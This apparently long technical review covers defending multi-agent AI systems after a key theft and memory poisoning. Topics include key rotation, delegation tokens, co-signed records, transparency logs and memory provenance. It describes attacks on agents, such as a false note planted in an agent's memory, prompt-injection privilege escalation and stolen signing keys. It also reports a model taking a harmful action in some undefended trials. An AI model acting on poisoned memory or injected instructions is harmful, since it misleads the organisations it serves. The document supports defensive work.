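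Suppose A's deployer holds the second-ranked key for routine changes and O keeps the first-ranked key offline. A thief steals the deployer's key and replaces every key on the list. O can use the first-ranked key to sign a new entry that points back to the last good one. The directory accepts O's entry because O's key ranked higher on the list in force before the thief's change, but only if the entry arrives within 72 hours of that change. If the thief has the first-ranked key, nobody can overrule the thief's changes.

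Because of the time limit, other parties, such as a supplier, cannot treat a change signed with a lower-ranked key as final for three days. The method also requires some trust in the directory, which could refuse a valid change or, when the log has two branches, present the wrong one. The directory can't forge a change, because it has none of the rotation keys. The account recovery guide for AT Protocol, which underlies Bluesky, advises users to register several rotation keys and store them in different secure places.

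### Protecting signatures made before the theft

The methods so far concern what happens after a theft, but a stolen key also casts doubt on signatures made before it, because the thief can backdate documents. Forward-secure signatures address that problem. Ross Anderson proposed the idea in 1997, and Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a formal definition and a practical scheme in 1999.

The simplest version for A would use 365 key pairs, one for each day of the year. The deployer publishes the 365 public keys as a dated list, and each night A permanently deletes that day's private key. A thief who copies A's keys on day 12 gets the keys for days 12 to 365, but not those for days 1 to 11. More compact schemes provide the same protection with a single public key. They compute each day's private key from the previous one with a function that nobody can run backwards.

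Neither version protects the days after a theft. A must be able to sign tomorrow without outside help, so its machine already holds everything needed to produce tomorrow's signature, and a thief who copies it all can sign as A too. The thief can also backdate documents within the current period. With daily keys, signatures from the morning of day 12 are as doubtful as those from the afternoon. Hourly keys would narrow the doubt to about an hour.

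A single old backup can undo this scheme's protection. If A's snapshot from day 10 at 00:00 includes the key for day 10, anyone who obtains the snapshot can sign for days 10 and 11, even though A has deleted those keys. Deployers should keep private keys out of snapshots under any of these methods.

### Comparing the methods for A

| Method | Who can replace the key | Thief has the current signing key | Thief has the recovery key | Attacker controls the issuer or directory |
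|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificates | The issuer | Can sign until the certificate expires, after one hour by default | There is no separate recovery key | Can certify a false key for any agent |
| KERI | The holder of the next key, together with the delegator if there is one | Can sign orders until the rotation, but cannot replace the key | Can take over permanently, unless a delegator can reverse it | There is no issuer, and a delegator's keys alone cannot replace the agent's key |
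| The Update Framework | A threshold of root holders, or whoever delegated to the key | Can sign within the key's role until someone replaces it | Can do nothing below the threshold, and can take over at the threshold | The distribution server can withhold a new list until the old one expires |
| did:plc | The holder of any rotation key | Can sign as the agent, but cannot change its keys | Can change the keys, but a higher-ranked key can undo this for 72 hours | The directory can refuse a change or show the wrong branch, but cannot forge one |
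| Forward-secure signatures | Nobody, without another method | Can sign for the current period and all later ones | There is no recovery key | Depends on how others obtained the public key |

In A's case, the alarm came 68 hours after the theft. With SPIRE's default settings, the certificate copied at 14:00 on day 12 would have expired by 15:00, and the thief would have had to return to A's machine every hour for a new one. With KERI, the thief could have signed orders for the whole 68 hours. The deployer could then have rotated to K1 and kept A's identifier.

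Under did:plc, the outcome would depend on which key the thief had copied. If the thief had only the signing key, the deployer could replace it at any time. If the thief had a lower-ranked rotation key and used it at once, the 72-hour window for reversing the change would end at 14:00 on day 15. O would have four hours after the alarm to find the change and reverse it.

Combining these methods seems best for an agent like A. Short-lived certificates limit the damage from an unnoticed theft, while a recovery key or threshold held by O, away from A's machine, covers the loss of the issuer. None of the methods can distinguish A's genuine orders from the thief's during the hours when both held a working key. Doing so requires evidence, separate from the signatures, of when each signature was made.

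### What Microsoft and Google provide

In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a company creates its agents from a blueprint, a shared template for agents of one type. One page of Microsoft's documentation says that each agent has its own credentials, but also that the credentials used for authentication are on the blueprint. The page on agent identities states more clearly that an agent identity has no credentials of its own, and that Microsoft authorises the blueprint to impersonate it and obtain access tokens for it.

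A and B are both purchasing agents, so a company could easily create them from one blueprint. A thief who copied the blueprint's credential could then obtain tokens for both agents, within the permissions that administrators had approved. In the original example B's key is safe, but here B would have no separate key. The thief could also delete existing agents and create new ones, which would receive any permissions set to pass down from the blueprint. The security company Semperis tested the product and found that every blueprint has this power over its agents by default and that the testers could not revoke it.

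A software maker can publish a blueprint for its customers to add to their own systems, so one stolen credential might expose agents at every customer that has added it.

An administrator can disable the blueprint, which stops all of its agents from authenticating and would halt B's work as well as A's. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity so that administrators can disable one without affecting the others. Disabling A alone works when an attacker has hijacked only A, but not when the attacker has the blueprint's credential and can request B's tokens instead.

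Microsoft therefore advises companies not to share a credential between unrelated blueprints and to avoid stored passwords in production. It recommends a managed identity, whose credentials Azure handles, so the company has no secret to store. Companies that use certificates should keep the private keys in a protected vault or hardware module and replace the certificates at least once a year. A thief who copied a key just after a replacement could use it for almost a year if nobody noticed, whereas the certificates that SPIRE issues last one hour.

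Google's Agent Identity gives each agent a SPIFFE name and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. By default, agents do not share identities, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. Google Cloud also binds access tokens to the agent's certificate, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it elsewhere. Deployers can switch this protection off. In Debian's copy of *_agent_identity_utils.py*, a file from Google's client library, an error message includes instructions for falling back to unbound tokens when the certificate is missing. Someone trying to get a broken agent running again might well follow them.

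Google also treats a replacement as a new agent. If a company deletes an agent and deploys another with the same name, code and configuration, Google Cloud gives the new one a different identifier and requires an administrator to grant its roles again. An agent that replaced A in this way would not inherit A's permissions, much as with Zhu and Wang's generations. Suppliers would also lose the link they need to identify the new agent as A's successor, so O would have to record that link elsewhere.

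## Keeping a signed record of delegation and history

After the alarm on day 15, O needs to find out who gave P and D their authority, which keys A used and when, and whether the file labelled as the day 10 snapshot is the one the deployer saved that night. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these facts afterwards, because the attacker had A's key for almost three days and could have signed plausible records with it. The parties therefore have to record these facts as they happen, in a form that a later thief cannot alter unnoticed.

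### What to write down before an incident

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and its field names are still placeholders.

| Record | Contents | Example from the purchasing chain |
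|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | O approves an unusually large order |
| Action | The operation, its target, and the agent and user behind it | P pays a supplier's invoice |
| Delegation | Who passes authority to whom, its scope and its expiry time | P lets D exchange 5 units before 18:00 |
| Authorization transition | The permissions before and after a change, its trigger, and who made it | O lowers A's spending limit |

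Each record has its own identifier, the identifier of the record that led to it, and a trace identifier shared by all records of the same task. An investigator can follow these links from P's payment back to A's order and to any approval behind that order. Replaying the authorization transitions in order also shows what authority A had at a given moment, such as 14:00 on day 12.

Every party records its own part. A service that carries out an action records the request it received, rather than the agent's account of it. Comparing these records helps when someone has stolen a key. If A's deployer has records of three orders on day 13 and the suppliers have records of five, the other two probably came from the thief. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the record store to be separate from the agent, since an agent that keeps its own records can prove little to outsiders. They acknowledge that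 their design does not help if a service refuses to keep records, or if all the parties collude.

An action record may include attestation evidence about the software that was running, but none of the four types covers an agent's saved states. O's deployers should therefore record the manifest of each generation and the hash of each snapshot, which recovery also needs.

### How OAuth records a chain of agents

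Today, the usual place for a delegation record is the access token itself. If P simply gave D its own token, D would gain all of P's access and a bank could not tell the two agents apart. Token exchange, an extension of OAuth that the IETF published in 2020, avoids this. In the purchasing chain, it could work as follows:

1. P asks D to exchange some money and sends a token that only D's service accepts.
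2. D sends that token to an authorization server, together with a token that identifies D.
3. The server checks both, decides how much access D should have, and issues a new token.
4. D presents the new token to the bank.

The new token names O as the party for whom the agents are working. It lists the agents in nested "act" fields, short for "actor":

```
"sub": "O",
"act": { "sub": "D",
         "act": { "sub": "P",
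                  "act": { "sub": "A" } } }
```

The outermost actor, D, is the one using the token now. P and A acted before it.

This is useful evidence, but all of it comes from the authorization server, which signs the token. Neither P nor A signs any part of it. Under the standard, services should also base their access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. The bank could therefore accept D's token after O revoked A, unless someone had added a separate check.

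The server may give D less access than P had, but the standard doesn't require it to. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked nine existing standards and token designs against eight requirements for delegation between agents. They judged that token exchange fully meets the requirement to record the chain, but only partly meets the one that authority shrink at every step.

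### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that enforce the narrowing of delegated authority mathematically. Any holder can add conditions to a macaroon without contacting the issuer. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a hash computed from a message and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce the right value.

Suppose O's authorization server has a secret key k and issues A a token for payments of up to 20 units each. A adds the condition "supplier S only" and passes the token to P. P adds "before 18:00" and passes it to D. The signatures are:

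s₀ = HMAC(k, "payments of up to 20 units")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier S only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 18:00")

D receives the text of all the conditions but only the last signature, s₂. To remove P's time limit, D would need s₁, and nobody can compute s₁ from s₂. D can still add another condition by using s₂ as the key for the next step. When D presents the token, the server recomputes the whole series from k and checks that the result matches the token's signature.

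Only a service that has the secret root key can check a macaroon, and any such service could also forge one. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check tokens without being able to issue them.

A narrowing token is still an incomplete record of lineage. The final signature proves that somebody added each condition, but not who. The conditions also apply to each token separately, so A could authorise 200 units of spending from a budget of 100 by handing out ten copies worth 20 units each. To prevent this, a service has to keep a running total. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets this way, along with the history of each session.

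Recent designs for agents differ mainly in how they choose the conditions. According to Zhou and Zhang, CAPMAS selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task's and then issues a macaroon, while AIP ties a signed credential to a single call. The cryptography guarantees only that later holders cannot widen the selected permissions, so if a model chooses too broad a scope at the start, every agent down the chain may receive it.

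### A broker between agents and their tools

Dantuluri and Sundi combine these ideas in a broker, a program that agents must send every tool call through. They assume that an attacker may fully control what an agent's model writes, so they never let the model decide whether an action is allowed.

Each agent first proves its identity to the broker with a SPIFFE-style credential. When P delegates to D, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only D's task and works only with D's credential. Only D can delegate that token further. On every tool call, the broker checks the token and its conditions, then adds the chain of delegation to a log. If O revokes a token, the broker also refuses all tokens derived from it.

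For comparison, they built a runtime that gives every agent the same broad bearer token and lets the model decide how to use it. They tried four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing its authority, replaying a stolen token, obtaining extra permissions through prompt injection, and taking over a sub-agent. All four succeeded against the ordinary runtime and failed against the broker.

The broker also resisted 11 attacks aimed at its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 under the ordinary runtime. A permission check took about 2.6 microseconds, and issuing a token took about 5.4.

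These figures are less impressive than they look. Guessing an HMAC value at random is practically impossible, so the 200,000 forgeries mainly tested the program for mistakes. The broker permits only the actions listed in a token, so the average of 1.5 only reflects how small the delegated tasks were. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on their finding that this number does not grow with the size of the system. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and have not released their code. None of the tests used a working language model.

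Dantuluri and Sundi's survey of existing software is perhaps more useful. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because its authorization rules use short-lived OAuth tokens, each restricted to one server. But MCP doesn't narrow authority at each step or record the chain from agent to agent. Many servers also don't apply the authorization rules in practice. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication.

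In the purchasing chain, a broker would have made a stolen token useless without the matching identity credential. An attacker with both could still use the token, as one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests confirmed. The broker would also have let A order from the supplier in the false note if A's grant covered that supplier.

### Who signs the link from P to D

A broker works only if every party trusts it, and D's company may not accept one that O controls. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines what evidence independent deployers can exchange without a shared authority or a public log. In the paper's system, the keys belong to the deployers rather than the agents. Each deployer's runtime signs a hash of everything its agents release, and a separate record describes each delegation.

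O could use the signed hashes to check that B's copy of the summary it received from A on day 11 was exactly what A's deployer had released, but not to check whether the summary was true.

Liu and Yu compare three constructions for the delegation records. To see how they differ, suppose a thief steals the key of D's deployer and wants O to believe, falsely, that P ordered a currency exchange. The thief has seen P's genuine record, R_P, and writes a false record, R_D, that names R_P as its parent.

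In a signed linked list, each record contains the hash of its parent record, and the child's deployer signs the record. The thief computes the hash of R_P, puts it in R_D and signs R_D with the stolen key. O accepts the false link because the signature on R_P is genuine, the signature on R_D is valid and the hash matches.

In a **Merkle chain**, each record contains one combined hash of all the records on the path from the original grant, so O can check a single ancestor without receiving the whole path. The thief can compute the combined hash from the existing records, so O accepts the false link here too.

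**Co-signed graph.** The deployers of P and D must both sign the following text:

link = (protocol label, H(R_P), all other fields of R_D)

The thief can supply only the signature of D's deployer. O rejects the link because the signature of P's deployer is missing. The thief can't reuse a signature from an earlier delegation, because that signature covers the exact fields of the earlier record.

The linked list protects against an attacker who has no stolen key. If each agent signed only its own record, an attacker could remove P from the path and the remaining signatures would still be valid. The parent hashes reveal the missing record. Each record also includes its depth (its distance from the start), so nobody can cut records off the end of a path undetected.

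Liu and Yu prove that an attacker with only the child's key cannot forge a link in the co-signed graph without breaking the signature scheme or the hash function. The forgery always works against the other constructions. In their tests, the verifier rejected all 27,000 altered or invalid chains. They note that this is evidence that the program follows its rules, not a measure of the cryptography's security.

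Creating and checking these records takes little time. On a laptop, checking the ancestry of a record at depth five took 24.3 microseconds for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle chain and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. Liu and Yu then ran 30 tasks under each of three conditions, using a real language model and an MCP tool. The average task took 770.8 milliseconds without evidence, 826.2 with the linked list and 813.1 with the co-signed graph. The co-signed graph requires more work than the linked list, so its faster time is probably chance variation in a small sample. Across three Amazon data-centre zones, creating the co-signed evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0, not counting time spent on encrypted connections or the model.

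P's deployer also has to be online whenever P delegates to D, which may be a bigger drawback. If the deployer does not sign in time, the delegation fails. Links between agents of the same deployer need only one signature, so someone who steals that deployer's key can rewrite the later part of the deployer's history under all three constructions.

The guarantees also assume that the runtime signs what the agent really released and that someone controls which deployers can join the registry of accepted keys. Without that control, an attacker could register as a new deployer and sign valid links. The co-signed graph also fails if the thief has the keys of both P's and D's deployers. The prototype has no full procedure for replacing keys or spreading news of a revocation.

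Co-signing would not have stopped the theft on day 12, because A is the parent in its link to P. The thief could use A's key to sign a new delegation and send it to P. If P belonged to another deployer, that deployer would have no obvious reason not to co-sign, which would complete the link. A second signature is useful only if the second signer knows something the thief cannot fake, such as whether O approved the order.

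### How a transparency log works

A deployer can still replace its own signed records, or withhold one that has become embarrassing. A transparency log makes this detectable. It is an append-only list, usually run by someone other than the parties writing to it, that produces short proofs about its contents. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

The following eight-entry log covers the main things O's deployers should record. It leaves out B's records and most of the nightly snapshots to keep the example small.

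| Entry | Content | What O can check after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O's grant to A | A's original budget was 100 units |
| 2 | The manifest of A's generation 1 | Which parts made up the approved version of A |
| 3 | A's public key K0 and the hash of K1 | Which key may replace K0 |
| 4 | A's delegation to P | What P could do on A's behalf |
| 5 | P's delegation to D, signed by both deployers | Whether P agreed to the link |
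| 6 | The hash of A's snapshot from day 10, 00:00 | Whether a saved file is the original snapshot |
| 7 | The hash of A's snapshot from day 11, 00:00 | The same for the next night |
| 8 | The revocation of K0 after the alarm | When suppliers should have stopped accepting K0 |

The log builds a Merkle tree from its entries. It hashes each entry to produce a leaf, h₁ to h₈, then hashes the leaves in pairs, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and continues hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, the root. A change to any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and gives the signed result to anyone who asks.

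An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an engineer wants to restore A from a file labelled as the snapshot from day 10. O hashes the file, checks that the result is the one in entry 6, and asks the log for proof that entry 6 belongs to the tree. The log replies with three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. O then computes:

h₆ = H(entry 6)

h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆)

h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

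root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 6 is in the log. O did not need to see any of the other entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same kind of log to agents' actions on a computer, cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

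A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose O saved the signed root early on day 10, when the log had six entries, and now receives a root for eight. The log sends h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. O uses the first two to recompute the old root and all three to recompute the new one:

old root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆)

new root = H(h₁₂₃₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈))

If both roots match, the first six entries are the same as before. If somebody had replaced entry 6 with the hash of a poisoned snapshot, h₅₆ would be different and at least one of the roots would not match. O saved the old root before the false note arrived at 09:00, so nothing the attacker did later could change it. An operator could still show O and a supplier two different logs, each internally consistent, so the readers also need a way to compare roots.

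Neither proof can show that the log lacks a particular entry. A supplier who wants to know that nobody has revoked K0 must read all of A's entries up to the latest root, or use a log with an index that can prove absence. The proofs also can't show that the log is complete, because they would still verify if A's deployer had never logged a delegation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents that use tools, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

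The log also shouldn't reveal O's business to competitors. The deployers can publish hashes and keep the records private. They should add a random number to each record before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short record, such as a budget of 100 units, by hashing likely values. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even a hash alone reveals that an interaction took place and roughly when.

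### Showing when a record existed

A thief with A's key can write any date on a purchase order. A trusted timestamp from an outside timestamping authority limits this. The deployer sends the authority the hash of a signed order. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result. The authority never sees the order itself. The IETF published a standard protocol for this in 2001.

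The timestamp proves that the order existed by the stated time. If A's order has a timestamp of 11:02 on day 12, the person who stole the key at 14:00 that day cannot have signed it. The thief could write another order at 16:00 and date it 11:00, but an honest authority would give it a timestamp of 16:00 or later. A supplier who requires timestamps can therefore still trust signatures A made before the theft, even without the forward-secure keys described earlier. An order dated before the theft but without a timestamp remains doubtful.

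A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain time. To show that the record was also created after a certain time, the deployer can include a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the newest root of a busy public log. The deployer must have written the record after that value was published.

Timestamps do not help much for orders after 14:00 on day 12, because both A and the thief could obtain genuine ones, so O needs other evidence. A's runtime could log every signature it makes and sign the log entries with a separate key. An order with a valid signature from A but no matching entry would then probably be the thief's. This works only if the thief took A's key without also taking control of the runtime or its logging key.

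Anyone who steals the timestamping authority's key can backdate records. Using two unrelated authorities reduces that risk. *Agent Flight Recorder* instead publishes hashes of its records on a blockchain, a public, ordered history that many computers maintain.

### Standards for agents' logs

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), now an internet standard, describes a general system for keeping signed records, known as SCITT. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks that the statement meets a registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can verify the receipt offline. A companion standard, the IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (2026), defines compact formats for inclusion and consistency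 proofs.

If the service's registration policy required O's signature for any change to A's key, a thief who had the key could not register a replacement. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so O should ask for consistency proofs when choosing a service. Birkholz and colleagues also state that transparency makes a dishonest or compromised issuer accountable for false statements but does not prevent the issuer from making them.

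SCITT's examples concern software supply chains. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft would apply it to agents by registering consequential delegations and actions in a SCITT log. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind requested an IETF session on forming a working group to define common record formats and ways to pass audit information between services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September, but it has no formal standing.

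Work on agents' credentials has gone further. An IETF working group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which proposes best practices based on OAuth and existing standards for identifying running programs.

Another approach starts from the agent's public description. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different organisations work together, an agent publishes an Agent Card listing its name, abilities and address. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) criticised existing implementations for treating the card as little more than a description and not tying its contents strongly to cryptographic evidence. It proposed recording the creation, update and revocation of agents' identities in a Merkle-tree log. A2A does allow an operator to sign a card, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered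 it, but an attacker could still present an old card that the operator had since replaced.

### Registries that record agents' versions

The Agent Name Service (ANS) addresses this by logging each new version. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) bases an agent's name on an internet domain that the agent's operator controls. A might be named ans://v1.0.0.agent-a.buyer.example. A registration authority checks who controls the domain, issues certificates and submits each registration, renewal, expiry and revocation to a SCITT-style log. It can also log a hash of the information in the agent's A2A card.

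Whenever the agent's software or abilities change, the operator has to register a new version and obtain a new identity certificate. A "supersedes" field links each version to the previous one, so outsiders can trace the agent's lineage. A supplier can request the agent's whole history from the log, with an inclusion proof for each event.

ANS bases continuity on control of the domain. If a different operator registers a version under A's domain, the authority must revoke the existing registration. That makes sense when a company sells its domain, but a thief who took over the domain could apparently use the same rule to get the genuine A revoked.

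GoDaddy, which sells domain names, already operates a registry based on ANS. Its public log records registrations, new versions, certificate renewals and revocations, and status changes, according to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*. An agent becomes active only when its log entry exists, according to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* says that the old version's certificate remains valid for 24 to 72 hours after an upgrade so that clients can switch over. An operator replacing a compromised version should request revocation at once rather than wait for this period to end.

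The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 23 June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. Companies including Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce expressed support. The April version of the IETF draft expires on 15 October.

The Linux Foundation says that ANS will let users verify an agent's permissions and check whether its code and operational history are unchanged. The draft by Courtney and colleagues describes a more limited system. Its log proves which version an operator declared and when, but the operator could declare version 1.0.0 and run something else. The draft leaves judgements about an agent's conduct to other services.

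The larger gap for O is that the ANS log does not cover delegations, memory or snapshots. Restoring A from the day 10 snapshot would leave its software and abilities unchanged, so the rules would not require a new version number. The compromised A and the restored one could then share a name, a version and an entry in the public log. To tell them apart, O would have to keep its own log and record the restored copy as a new generation.

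## Finding when the compromise began and how far it spread

When the alarm comes on day 15, O has to find out when A's memory was compromised and when A's key was. The false note entered the memory at 09:00 on day 10, and the attacker copied the key at 14:00 on day 12. O needs the first time to decide which saved states to trust and the second to decide which signatures to trust.

| Period | A's memory | Signatures made with A's key |
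|---|---|---|
| Before 09:00 on day 10 | Clean | A's own |
| From then until 14:00 on day 12 | Contains the false note | A's own |
| After 14:00 on day 12 | Contains the false note | A's or the thief's |

An investigator who discovers only the theft could easily restore A from the wrong snapshot. The last snapshot before the theft dates from 00:00 on day 12, when the note had already been in A's memory for 39 hours. The snapshot's hash would still match the log, because the deployer did save that state.

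Between the two dates, A's signatures are genuine but its decisions may be unsound. A may have signed an order on day 11 only because the note recommended that supplier. O cannot disown such an order as a forgery and has to treat it as A's mistake.

### Estimating the two dates

O dates the corruption by looking for the earliest stored entry that contains the false claim, then the web page, e-mail or message it came from. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) does this with trajectory logs, which record an agent's actions during a task, such as calling a tool or recalling a memory. Conventional tools for tracing data through software are less suitable because they record what the program's code does rather than what the agent does.

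The theft of a signing key is hard to date because copying a key doesn't change it. The first forged signature shows only that the theft had happened by then. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016), a design for website certificates, avoids this difficulty by requiring issuers to log every certificate before anyone accepts it. The issuer can then treat the first malicious log entry as the moment of compromise, since no one will accept a forgery that isn't in the log.

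Setting the cut-off at the first forged order O finds is unsafe if O's suppliers accept unlogged orders. Suppose that order dates from 20:00 on day 12. The thief could have signed others during the previous six hours and kept them for later. O should therefore set the cut-off at the earliest time the theft could have happened, such as the first unexplained access to A's machine. O may then have to recheck some honest orders, but a cut-off that is too late would let forgeries through.

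### Sorting the signatures

Suppose that on day 16 a supplier produces an order nobody has seen before. It has a valid signature from A's old key and is dated day 11, but the thief could have backdated it. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* explains that a signer can't disown a forgery if nobody can tell whether the signature came before or after the theft.

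Only an outside timestamp or a log entry made before the theft can show that the thief didn't sign the order. Evidence that it was signed *after* some moment, such as the broadcast time statements in *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023), doesn't help, because the thief could copy day 11's statement into an order written on day 15.

With a cut-off at 14:00 on day 12, O could sort five orders as follows.

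| Date on the order | Outside evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | Log entry from day 9 | A signed it, before the note arrived |
| Day 9 | None | Unproven, even if it is genuine |
| Day 11 | Log entry from day 11 | A signed it, perhaps because of the note |
| Day 11 | None, first seen on day 16 | Unproven, and possibly backdated |
| Day 13 | Log entry from day 13 | A or the thief signed it |

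The rule is to reject any signature from the stolen key, whatever date it carries, unless it has outside evidence from before the cut-off or O can confirm the order in some other way.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to signed receipts for agents' actions. It dates each receipt by when the log added it, not by the time the signer wrote in it. But its cut-off is the time of revocation, not of the theft. If O revoked A's key on the morning of day 15, everything the thief had logged since day 12 would remain valid. That cut-off works for routine key changes, but after a theft O also needs to publish the earlier cut-off.

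The rule is hard on honest suppliers, because a supplier with a genuine but unlogged order from day 9 has the same evidence as someone with a good forgery. O would have to find the order in its own records and sign it again with A's new key. *SealClub* (2022), a system for authenticating paper documents, uses timestamps so that issuers don't have to reissue everything they signed before a theft.

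The work of reissuing can discourage revocation. *PKISN* calls some certificate issuers "too big to be revoked", because revoking their keys would invalidate every legitimate certificate they had signed. O could also be tempted to leave a stolen key in force if A had thousands of unlogged orders outstanding.

### Why searching for the false text is not enough

O next has to find everything the false note influenced. Investigators mark data as "tainted" if the note may have influenced it, but tainted data can still be true.

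Searching every memory for the note's wording would miss much of the spread, because agents constantly summarise and rephrase what they store. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, therefore measures persistence and propagation separately. Persistence means the agent still retrieves the original poisoned entry, while propagation means it has written the poison into new entries or previously harmless old ones. O could delete the original note and still have its contents in a later summary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that contamination can return from search indices and copies after an apparently successful clean-up.

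Programs that scan for malicious text don't help much with this kind of attack. *memorywire* (2026) tested several of these detectors on a memory containing 30 poisoned entries. They scored 0.036 on a recovery scale where doing nothing scores 0. The detectors look for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets, whereas A's note is a plausible statement about a supplier. Tracing where entries came from and rolling them back worked better, but no automatic method that left the rest of the memory intact could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise true and useful entry.

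If nobody recorded where entries came from, O has to infer it. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks suspect memories after an attack by estimating how much each one contributed to the harmful behaviour and by looking for entries that fit oddly with the rest. O can start with the highest-ranked entries, but a low-ranked entry may still be poisoned.

### Recording which memories influenced which

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records these links as the agent writes. Whoever writes an entry signs it, and a Merkle log stores its hash. The entry also lists its parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the model's context at the time, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence.

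Every entry has a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material, and 3 for external text such as a web page. A new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(new entry) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent with weight above τ }

Suppose A's false note came from a web page, so its level is 3. On day 11, A writes a summary based on the note (weight 0.8) and an instruction from O (weight 0.6, level 0). If τ is 0.3, both parents count and the summary's level is 3. A may still use the summary to answer questions, but a separate check stops A from using it to justify a payment. If the note's weight had been 0.2, the rule would have ignored the note and marked the summary as trusted.

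The weights can be set in three ways. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, which misses little but marks a great deal. The second uses another language model to judge the influence. The third reads the model's internal attention values, which requires access to its parameters. Ouyang and Hou did not test this third method.

They compared MemLineage with no defence and with signatures alone, on three kinds of attack:

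| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants an entry that a trigger phrase activates | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| The attacker gets a poisoned entry stored under the agent's own signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The attacker plants only suggestive text, which the agent turns into a harmful summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

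Signatures alone fail against the last two because the agent really did sign the entries. A's false note belongs in the same category.

These results come from a deterministic test program that ran scripted attacks without a language model. They show that the rules work as designed when the software has recorded the parents correctly. They don't show how often a real model would fall for an attack or how well a real judge would set the weights. Ouyang and Hou also ran small tests with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, compared with none under MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, even without a defence.

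A threshold that looks safe for one summary can be too high for a long chain of summaries. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gave the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before, so the weights were 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the warning remained after three links but was gone after five, so the last summary counted as trusted.

By default, MemLineage trusts an entry when no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, so an attacker can succeed by keeping the weights low or by getting the agent to write without a recorded parent. Stricter settings blocked both attacks in the test program, but refusing payments based on entries without parents also blocked legitimate reminders that a user had stored directly.

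MemLineage also assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key. From 14:00 on day 12, the thief could sign entries as A, and any agent that accepts A's signature as proof of origin might store them as A's. O should therefore treat everything that arrived under A's signature from that time on as suspect, even if its recorded parents look clean.

### Fixing trust by origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an entry's authority should not depend on an estimate of influence. In Louck's TMA-NM design, a monitor outside the model labels each item by the channel it arrived through, such as the user, an authenticated tool or the open web. Anything derived from untrusted material stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. A trusted tool's output is also untrusted if its input was. An untrusted item can justify a payment only if two independent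 trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that exact payment.

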